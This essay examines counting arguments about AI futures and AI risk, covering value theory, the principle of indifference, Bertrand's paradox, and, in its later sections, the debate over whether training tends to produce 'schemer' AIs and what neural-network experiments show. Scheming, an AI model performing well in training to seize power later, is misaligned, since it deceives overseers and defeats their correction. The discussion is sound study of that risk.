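On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect a few uses of matter and energy to produce far more value than nearly all others, so a mostly-great future would have to devote most of the reachable universe to something very close to the best use.

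Linear views also imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. One way to avoid it is to hold that value has an upper limit. If a happy solar system already comes near the limit, a great many futures would too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions of this idea are still fussy.

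Their first argument concerns views that put the limit on the value of the whole universe. The universe is very large and probably contains many alien civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curved relationship between what humanity does and the total value is almost a straight line. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results showing that when a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, many theories that don't simply add up value give the same practical verdicts as theories that do.

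Suppose the value of the universe is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of flourishing, and that humanity can add 100 units. In an empty universe, half of humanity's resources would secure 99 per cent of the value it could add. If aliens had already supplied a million units, half the resources would secure only about 50 per cent, as on a linear view. But this result depends on the shape of the curve. If value is instead 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which also levels off at 1, the aliens' flourishing reduces the value of every human contribution by the same factor, so half the resources still secure almost all the value humanity could add. The curve is nearly straight over humanity's contribution only if that contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a limit on value low enough to match common sense may not meet that condition.

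Other views apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes. On these views, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit, and a civilisation later fills all 10²² reachable stars, with flourishing lives around every star but one and only suffering around the last. Someone who scores goods and bads separately, each on a curve that levels off, gives the goods almost 1, where 1 is the limit. If the curve for bads mirrors the curve for goods, the one star of suffering subtracts at least 0.5, so the future isn't mostly great even though only one part in 10²² has gone wrong.

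If you subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve, the total stays close to 1. This is the main easygoing view the authors find, but they think it has serious problems. It implies that a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be as good as extinction, and that adding a happy society around one more star would make that future mostly great. If badness has no lower limit, a very small chance of an enormous hell also outweighs any likely utopia, so the view may favour human extinction.

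These objections are strong, but the rival views also have strange consequences. Under separate counting, for example, one bad star could halve the value of 10²² good ones, and a reader who finds that absurd has a reason to reject separate counting. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that an easygoing view has drawbacks, but they don't show that it is probably false.

MacAskill has since proposed a different theory, which also changes which futures count as good. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) observes that on almost every existing theory, the best future consists of one extremely efficient kind of life copied as often as physics allows. MacAskill thinks such a future would lose something important. On his theory, experiences occupy a space of possible types, and each adds value at its own point and just around it. The first few experiences of a kind add nearly their full value, and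 further near-copies add less and less. A universe of identical blissful minds, which might be perfect on a linear view, would therefore score badly. A varied civilisation would do better, but it could still fall well short of the best possible future because each experience covers only a tiny part of the space.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who builds a model of value and adjusts its measurements to fit their own intuitions will get those intuitions back as results. MacAskill says he chose parts of his model because they avoid conclusions he finds unacceptable. This is a normal way to do moral philosophy, but it makes the model poor evidence about what share of possible futures are good.

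Accounting for moral uncertainty doesn't settle the share of good futures either. In one of Forethought's examples, a person divides their confidence equally among three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia just qualifies as mostly great. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the gap is larger on the unbounded view, the one that gives 0.0001, so that view should count for more, which would lower the average. Philosophers don't agree on how to compare these gaps across moral views.

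### Falling short without catastrophe

A future that scores low on this scale need not be miserable, as Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Even in a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value, the joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far. A forecaster who worries about a future worse than today's should count common-sense utopia as a success, whatever fraction of the possible value it achieves.

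*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) is mainly concerned with whether to prioritise humanity's survival or the quality of the future if humanity survives. MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent and the value of the future, given survival, below 10 per cent of the best feasible. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10, removing all the risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent (80 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent), or 36 times as much. The calculation compares two complete solutions and doesn't show that either is practical. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving surviving futures as the strongest argument against his position.

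A reader in the same discussion accepted that the target was narrow but questioned whether anyone should aim for it. The paper compares the search for a great future to an expedition looking for a small island. The reader instead compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew could make it more seaworthy and settle for a very good region. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that society will reach a great future, steady improvement might achieve more than a failed search for one.

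Including futures worse than extinction would instead lower the average, perhaps by a lot. Moorhouse says the series leaves them out to keep the argument focused, though he considers them neither unlikely nor unimportant. The product model cannot produce such futures because none of its factors goes below zero.

### Whether futures are either superb or worthless

How much it matters to miss the target depends on how good the futures outside it are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because any sufficiently good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. Zach Stein-Perlman holds a strong version of this view. A commenter in *How binary is longterm value?*, a 2022 forum discussion, quotes him as giving substantial credence to a future at least 99 per cent as good as the best, and almost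 all the remaining probability to futures worth close to nothing. If he is right, the only thing worth changing is the probability of reaching a near-best future.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this division, which it calls Dichotomy. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so someone who considered only survival would choose the worse option.

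The paper's best argument is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than any other, and groups that favour the best use control 30 per cent of the galaxies. The total value is then about 30 per cent of the maximum, which is neither superb nor worthless, and it changes in proportion to the share those groups control. This argument is convincing if a few large groups share space in proportions that could easily have been different. If a single power controls everything, the all-or-nothing picture becomes more plausible.

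Uncertainty about how value is distributed is also a reason to doubt that futures fall into two sharply separated groups. Someone split evenly between an all-or-nothing distribution and a spread-out one should expect a good deal of probability in the middle. Even the five-factor product model, which makes mostly-great futures so rare, has no cluster at the top. About 47 per cent of its futures have values between 0.01 and 0.24, or roughly 2 to 50 per cent of the benchmark.

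Defenders of the division can reply that the best use of resources may be so much better than the alternatives that everything else has almost no value by comparison. The evidence for this is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years of nothing much. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this preference suggests that they don't consider the best possible experience a thousand times better than their best moments. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position, which is reasonable because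 none of this evidence comes from minds designed to be happy.

The paper says that almost all possible ways of using matter and energy probably have no value, but that it doesn't follow that almost all *likely* ways have none. Similarly, most ways of shaping metal don't produce a machine that flies, but that doesn't make people unlikely to build one that does.

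## Whether counting possible outcomes gives a probability

We can infer that an outcome is improbable from its small share of the possible outcomes only if we have a rule for converting shares into probabilities. The usual rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility equal probability unless there is a reason to favour one. A counting argument infers "we should expect an X" from "there are more possible Xs than Ys", and most people who make one rely on this principle.

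Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle of indifference, explains its appeal in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). If probability measures how much reason you have to believe something, and you have no more reason to believe one possibility than another, the two must have the same probability. He thinks this is close to true by definition. But people can usually divide the same possibilities in several ways, which creates a problem for the principle.

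### Three answers to one question

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses it to criticise arguments about AI. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. There are three reasonable answers for the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

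- **One third.** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc opposite the first.
- **One half.** Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle lie halfway between the centre and the circle, so the chord is longer than a side if the point falls in the inner half.
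- **One quarter.** Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. If a machine drew the chords, you could find the right answer by looking at how it worked, but the word "random" alone doesn't determine one. The post's author thinks the same is true of the goals of future AI systems, and compares a list of possible goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

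The answers can differ by much more than a factor of two. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is safe if its values lie within half the greatest possible distance from human values. If probability is spread evenly over distance, half of all AIs are safe. If values are instead points in a 100-dimensional ball centered on human values, and probability is spread evenly over its volume, the safe share is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The AIs and the definition of safety are the same in both cases, so a tiny share can result entirely from the choice of how many dimensions to count.

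### Doom or no doom

Lists of separate outcomes have the same problem. If the list is "doom" and "no doom", the principle gives doom a probability of one half. MIRI rejects that inference, but a longer list doesn't fix the problem. Splitting "doom" into extinction by machines, extinction by engineered disease and permanent dictatorship raises its probability to 75 per cent. If instead "doom" stays whole and "no doom" is split into nine kinds of good future, the probability of doom falls to 10 per cent. With *k* bad entries and *m* good ones, it is *k*/(*k* + *m*), which can take almost any value between 0 and 1 depending on how the outcomes are divided.

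Other ways of listing the outcomes make extinction look nearly impossible. Suppose the number of people alive after superintelligence arrives is equally likely to be anything from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation. Extinction is then one possibility among a vast number. Or suppose each living person has a separate 50% chance of survival. About half of humanity would then survive, and extinction would be as unlikely as a coin landing tails some eight billion times in a row. These are bad arguments, but they depend on treating every listed possibility as equally likely, and so does counting the possible arrangements of matter and noting that hardly any contain people.

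Applying the rule to several lists at once also leads to a contradiction. "Extinction or not" gives extinction a probability of one half, "lasting dictatorship or not" gives dictatorship one half, and "a free and happy society or not" gives that society one half. At most one of these outcomes can happen, yet their probabilities add up to 150 per cent.

Sometimes one way of listing the possibilities is plainly better than another. In one of Huemer's examples, a stranger has a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1 in 52. Somebody could divide the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "something else", then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs, and get 1 in 6, but nobody finds this natural. His example of a car journey is harder. Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that she took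 less than an hour and a half is one half. If all average speeds from 50 to 100 miles per hour are equally likely, it is two thirds, because she must have averaged more than 66.7. Speed and time both seem natural. Forecasting AI is more like Sue's case than the card example, because forecasters have no agreed list of possible outcomes.

### When the space is infinite

If the space of possible outcomes is infinite, it may be impossible to assign equal probabilities across it. Philosophers have debated this problem in discussing the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the claim that life could exist only if certain physical constants fell within narrow ranges. Its defenders conclude that a universe with life was improbable, and that a designer, or perhaps a multitude of universes, must explain it. Like the argument about AI outcomes, theirs infers a small probability from a narrow target.

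In *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) object to that move. Suppose a constant could have been any positive number and is equally likely to fall in any interval of length one. Infinitely many such intervals fit end to end in that range. If each has a probability of one in a billion, the first billion and one add up to more than 1, and any other positive probability also gives a total above 1 once enough intervals are added. If each has a probability of zero, the infinite sum is zero, although the constant must fall somewhere. Such a weighting cannot be normalised, meaning it cannot be scaled to add up to 1.

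If this is right, it makes no difference how narrow the range is. An argument from a life-permitting range of 1.000 to 1.001 is no better than one from a range of 0.001 to 10,000,000, which seems absurd. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, accepts that the two arguments are equally good and defends both as reasonable. He proposes requiring the probabilities of separate cases to add up to the probability of the whole only when there are finitely many cases. Every limited range can then have probability zero while the whole has probability 1. This makes a life-permitting range improbable, but a wide range is exactly as improbable as a narrow one, so narrowness still doesn't strengthen the argument. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (2005), also deny that a finely tuned universe must be improbable.

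The physicist Luke Barnes replies in *Fine-tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* (2018) that anyone who tests a theory with free parameters (numbers that the theory leaves open) faces the same difficulty. Scientists do test such theories, so there must be acceptable weightings. But a weighting that works on an infinite range cannot be perfectly even. Somebody has to choose where to put more of the probability and justify that choice by something other than the size of the range.

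A further difficulty is that there may be infinitely many good AI outcomes as well as bad ones. If someone lists them all by alternating good and bad, about half of any long stretch of the list is good. If someone else follows each good outcome with 99 bad ones, about 1 per cent is good. Both lists contain exactly the same outcomes, because neither kind ever runs out. The proportion therefore depends on the order of the list. You could avoid the infinity by counting only minds that fit into a fixed amount of computer memory, but Bertrand's problem would remain.

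### The best case for counting

Defenders of counting have a good answer to the problem of infinity, which is to give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. They write each goal as a string of 0s and 1s in a fixed language where no complete description is the beginning of another. A goal whose shortest description has *L* bits gets a weight of 2^−*L*. The weights then never add up to more than 1, even with infinitely many goals. A goal that takes 20 bits gets a weight of about one millionth, and a goal that takes 1,000 bits gets about 1 in 10³⁰¹. If human welfare is as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks, the goal of promoting it gets almost no weight.

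The choice of language still matters. Suppose that in a new language a single 0 means "human welfare" and every other description is a 1 followed by the old description. The weights still add up to no more than 1, but human welfare now gets one half. A theorem guarantees that the lengths of an outcome's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But even a translator of only 1,000 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of 10³⁰¹.

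The obvious objection is that somebody rigged the second language. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* turns this into a general defence of counting arguments. The exchange's deliberately silly example is an AI that spends all its time building anime cat-girls. If a theoretical agent's goal were a random string weighted by length, the commenter would bet about a million to one against getting that AI. To make it likely, you would have to write cat-girls into the weighting. The commenter thinks friendliness to humans also gets a tiny share under nearly every weighting, unless somebody has put in a lot of very specific information.

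In reply, the post calls this "just a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that nearly every weighting has some property, you need a way to weight the weightings, which raises the same problem again. The logic is correct, but I think a weaker version of the defence holds. The weightings people write down without thinking about humans (by volume, by length of description, by number of arrangements) tend to give human welfare very little weight, and we can notice this without counting all the weightings. That is some evidence that a process which ignores human welfare is unlikely to produce it by accident.

 

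The rarity of good futures among possible ones isn't evidence that the real process ignores human welfare. The author uses legs as an example. Presumably only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs turned out not to be so hard to get. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us, and the author thinks we can't settle this by studying the space of possibilities alone.

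### Whether one can refuse to give odds

The author says the cat-girl AI should not then have a probability of one half. Even someone deeply ignorant of the process shouldn't give it one half, and perhaps shouldn't give any number. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty that a person cannot express as odds.

The commenter answers with a bet about a superintelligence that arrives in a separate reality, where it can't affect you but you will learn how things went. You win a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. It would be absurd to refuse, and the commenter argues that by accepting you reveal a probability. But accepting reveals very little, because the bet is favourable as long as the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion, so an optimist and a confirmed pessimist would both take it.

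The author concedes that their attitude implies some odds, but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing at odds further from even. Someone with that attitude could hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If your range for a good outcome is 10 to 80 per cent, you would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the outcome is good, sell one for $80 or more, and decline every price in between. This is consistent, but you can't always decline. A government that has to either allow or forbid a project can't decline to choose, and a range that wide may not tell it what to do.

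Huemer has a deeper objection to refusing all odds. The probability of a hypothesis *h* given evidence *e* is normally

P(*h* given *e*) = P(*h* and *e*) ÷ P(*e*).

If the terms on the right have no value before any evidence comes in, no amount of evidence can give one to the term on the left. Someone who rejects every starting probability can therefore never call a scientific theory probable. Huemer raises this objection against people who think starting probabilities are completely indeterminate. He grants that if someone starts with a range and accepts some further conditions, evidence will typically narrow it. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer a precise probability from counting outcomes to a range.

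### Which possibilities to treat as equal

Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but applies it only "at the most explanatorily basic level", which means assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. He counts causes as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later ones, and parts as more basic than the wholes they make up.

In his simplest example, somebody draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on, so the principle applies to the three colours and gives a probability of one third that the lamp is on, rather than the one half that comes from counting "on" and "off". Likewise, Sue's speed explains how long her journey took, so the principle applies to speed and the answer in her case is two thirds.

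In another of his examples, which is close to the debate about AI, scientists have made an artificial conscious brain and put it into one of four million possible states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. The chance that the brain is in pain is 2.5 per cent, because the physical state explains the feeling. Treating "pain, pleasure, neither" as equally likely would wrongly give one third.

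At first, this seems to support counting arguments. It rules out "doom or no doom" as the set of outcomes to count, and seems to favor counting an AI's possible internal states instead. The commenter in the LessWrong exchange proposes such a count, covering every way of setting the parameters of an enormous neural network. On the commenter's account, some settings would make the network a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would make it a friendly one.

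But training produces a network's parameters from data, a scoring rule and a partly random starting point, so the trained parameters are not the basic level. Under Huemer's rule, the forecaster should apply the principle of indifference at the start of that process, for instance to the random starting parameters, and then work out where training takes each of them. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible final goals are good. Counting goals gives a 1 per cent probability of a good one. But if there are 1,000 equally likely starting points and training takes 600 of them to a good goal, the probability is 60 per cent. If training takes none of them there, it is zero. Developers choose the data and the scoring rule for reasons, so a forecaster isn't ignorant about them in the way the principle requires.

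The restriction also has limits. Sue might have had an appointment and adjusted her speed to arrive on time. The duration would then explain the speed, and the answer would go back to one half. Developers who keep changing an AI's training until it behaves as they want are a little like Sue with an appointment. Huemer also accepts that people often don't know the most basic level. He suggests that they use the most basic one they know of and, if they discover a more basic one, revise to what they would have believed had they known about it all along. He allows that there may be no definite probability when no set of possibilities explains the others.

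The choice of level also determines whether a forecaster can learn from experience. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, imagines 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If each of the others could be black or white and every combination is equally likely, the chance that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, whatever we have seen. A forecaster who gave equal probability to every possible sequence of good and bad surprises from AI would likewise give the next surprise a one-half chance of being good, even after 98 good ones in a row.

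Huemer would apply the principle to the underlying chance of a good result instead, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *i* good results and no bad ones, the probability that the next is good is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), so after 98 good results it is 99 per cent. This assumes that the underlying chance stays the same from one case to the next, which is doubtful for systems that keep getting more capable.

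### What the size of mind design space proves

Yudkowsky makes two different claims about the space of possible minds. In a 2008 essay he considers all minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify (a million in later writing). Any statement that *every* such mind has some feature has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any statement that *at least one* does has as many chances to be true. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that an intelligent machine must be kind, because a single exception refutes that claim.

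Counting possible minds doesn't tell us what a machine that people build will probably be like. A million bits allow about 10^301,030 different strings. Suppose only one string in 10^300,000 describes a mind with some property P. There are still about 10^1,030 possible minds with P. A random draw would practically never find one, but an engineer who wanted P might succeed at the first attempt. The count is therefore compatible with any probability that the machine has P. The huge number of possible minds also supports the claim that some possible superintelligence cares about people as much as it supports the claim that one is cruel.

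In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges collects passages in which Yudkowsky seems to go further. In one, he claims that a superintelligence with a *randomly generated* utility function wouldn't do anything worthwhile with the galaxy. This conditional claim is probably true, but nobody plans to generate a utility function at random. In another, he claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This claim is about the machines people will actually build, and the size of mind design space can't support it.

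Gyges compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Evolution can make a new protein by altering an existing one. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar, so it is fairly easy to get one by altering the other. AI developers also build on what they already have. Gyges adds that if they drew at random, they would hardly ever get a mind at all, because an untrained network produces only noise.

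This last point shows that an AI's *abilities* are not a random draw. Its goals could still be close to arbitrary if training selects strongly for ability and only weakly for goals. Gyges also goes too far in calling the count the core of MIRI's case. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training leaves an AI with odd preferences is about the selection process, and it could be right even if every count of possible minds is useless.

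### How much a count should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the selection process is blind to human welfare, and a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome if it isn't. If a blind process succeeds one time in a million, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.4,

or 20.00005 per cent. If a blind process succeeds one time in 10^9,999, the overall chance is 20 per cent. Once the target is small, making it smaller still has almost no effect. The forecast depends on the other two numbers, which come from knowledge of how people build and use AI.

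The commenter who defends counting makes a similar argument, illustrated with what the commenter calls the first numbers to come to mind. In this example, a random superintelligent network has about one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly. If developers build it from a model they have already pretrained, the chance is around 20 per cent, and after further training perhaps 50. The commenter says almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting figure. The post's author agrees that a count is some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it reflects how developers train real systems.

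Counting possible outcomes can give a forecaster a starting point, and it can show that a good outcome would need a cause. But the count matters very little once the forecaster knows something about the causes at work. People know a fair amount about those causes in neural networks. They know, for example, that if they only counted the networks that fit the training data, they would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on new examples.

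## What neural networks show about counting arguments

Researchers can check that prediction by counting the functions a network might learn, then training networks and seeing which ones they learn. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this comparison in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) to dispute an argument about deceptive AI from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023).

### Why there seem to be more schemers

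Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as a way of getting power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming has to want gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cares about the long run and has worked out that good behaviour now will help it later. Many more goals therefore fit a schemer than a non-schemer.

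According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version, because training might favour one kind of model even if the other kind is more numerous. In the hazy version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". For models that pursue goals and understand their own situation, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent. Carlsmith also notes that the argument resembles the claim that alignment is a narrow target among possible goals, except that he counts only goals that would earn high reward in training.

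### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Their example comes from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. A function here is a table that gives one of these sums, right or wrong, for every pair. The number of possible tables is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10^430,100,828.

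The training set had 992 problems. A table that gets all of them right can contain anything in its other 99,999,008 entries, so there are about 10^430,096,561 such tables. If you picked one at random, each unseen answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, so you would expect about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of tables that score above 50 per cent, but their software rounded it to zero. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

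Trained networks nevertheless learn to add numbers they have never seen. The count also implies that larger networks, which can represent more tables, should do worse on new problems, but wider networks usually do better. Belrose and Pope also give a vaguer argument, modelled on the one for scheming, that networks should overfit because there are "lots of ways" to do so. They point out that experience has refuted this too. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Turner, who quoted a draft of their essay in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), likewise held that the counting argument for scheming provides "~0 evidence".

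### Bad networks close to good ones

An older experiment shows that networks can represent the bad tables, so an inability to represent them does not explain why networks generalise. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained "poisoned" networks by adding a second penalty. The usual penalty punishes wrong answers on the training data, and the added one punishes *right* answers on a separate set of examples. A large enough network can satisfy both, so it fits the training data but fails on other examples.

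In a toy task, the network had to sort points arranged in a spiral into two classes. The researchers recorded its parameters at regular intervals during ordinary training and found a poisoned network close to each recorded set. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training still ended at a network that scored 98.5 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one had the same design and starting parameters, and neither made mistakes on the training data. On new images, the ordinary network scored 97.1 per cent and the poisoned one 28.2.

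Other methods do overfit. Huang and colleagues also trained a neural network and a linear model on 50,000 small images. The network had about 270,000 parameters and the linear model about 298,000. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network scored 92 per cent on new images and the linear model only 49 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from the number of parameters alone which would do better.

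This supports Carlsmith's reply to the essay. He says that before anyone had evidence about neural networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. He imagines that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that Bob also went out for entertainment last week, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have led you to expect the cinema, but that mistake gives you little reason to change your mind about the restaurant.

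The reply is a reasonable defence of the hazy argument as a starting point. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count, but he doesn't think neural networks' success at avoiding overfitting shows whether training favours schemers.

### Counting parameter settings instead

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training sets parameters, and many different parameter settings can produce the same function. Counting settings instead of functions therefore weights each function by the number of settings that produce it.

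Suppose a network has 100 adjustable bits. A simple rule might fix 20 of them and leave the other 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings would produce it. A table full of odd exceptions might fix 90 bits, so only 2¹⁰ settings would produce it. The simple rule has 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) times as many settings. Addition is a much simpler rule than nearly all the tables that agree with it on 992 problems, so counting settings may well lead us to predict that networks learn to add.

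Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks this rescues the counting argument about goals. He argues that specifying an AI with some goal or other takes less information than specifying one whose goal is helpfulness. If the specification leaves the goal open, the AI will end up with an arbitrary goal, which will probably be bad. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, you can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong.

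Simplicity may not favour schemers much. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model, so a simpler goal can free up very little space. A schemer also has to reason from its real goal to good behaviour in training, which might use 0.1 per cent of its available steps of computation. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Byrnes replies that anyone who worries about powerful AI already assumes it can plan and deceive, so the resources needed to have those abilities are irrelevant. Using them still takes extra computation, though he suspects the amount is tiny.

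### Measuring the volume

Most networks have parameters that vary continuously, so researchers measure volume instead of counting settings. The volume of a behaviour is the share of parameter space that produces it, or equivalently the chance that parameters drawn at random from a fixed distribution will produce it. When there are many parameters, small differences in the width of two regions produce enormous differences in their volume. If one region is 1 per cent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is about 10^4,321 times as large. Huang and colleagues estimated that for the house-number task, the regions around good networks were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around poisoned ones.

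According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because settings that generalise occupy most of the volume of parameter settings that fit the training data. If so, gradient descent needs no special preference for good solutions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an early test by Mingard and colleagues, compared the chance that gradient descent would arrive at a given function with the chance that a randomly drawn network would compute it, counting only networks that made no mistakes on the training data. The two probabilities matched closely, and the researchers concluded that gradient descent was not the main source of the preference for simple functions.

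Other researchers did the random drawing directly, using a method called guess and check. Chiang and colleagues (2022) reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that it generalised worse, and attributed the earlier result to details of the set-up. Guessing takes so long that they could use at most 32 training examples and two categories.

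*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) explains some of the disagreement by studying a simplified kind of network that mathematicians can analyse exactly. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than one random draw that ignores the training data. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

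Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at the amount of training data. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each of which could take only two values. Nobody could check every setting of such a network, so the researchers used a random walk. Their program changed a few parameters at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The amount of steering it needed showed how common each combination was. These are the results for their basic network on images of handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10 per cent:

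| Training examples | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three network designs and both collections of images, though it didn't shrink with every increase in examples. With 600 examples, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead.

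Hubinger's count does fairly well on this test. A random *function* that fits the training data would score about 10 per cent on new images, however many examples it had fitted, whereas a typical *parameter setting* that fits 600 examples scores 75 per cent. Gradient descent has a further effect that volume doesn't explain. These results come from small image classifiers, and nobody has run the same test on the goals of a large language model.

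In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved a trained network's parameters in random directions until its outputs changed by more than a set amount. They used those distances to estimate the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in the same region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, the chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

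The figure leaves out any distant parameter settings that behave the same way, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their estimates are. Even so, an ordinary training run reached this region, so gradient descent can reach a region that takes up a tiny share of parameter space. They also found that a poisoned image network occupied less volume than an ordinary one, which agrees with the earlier work.

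### When the largest region is the wrong one

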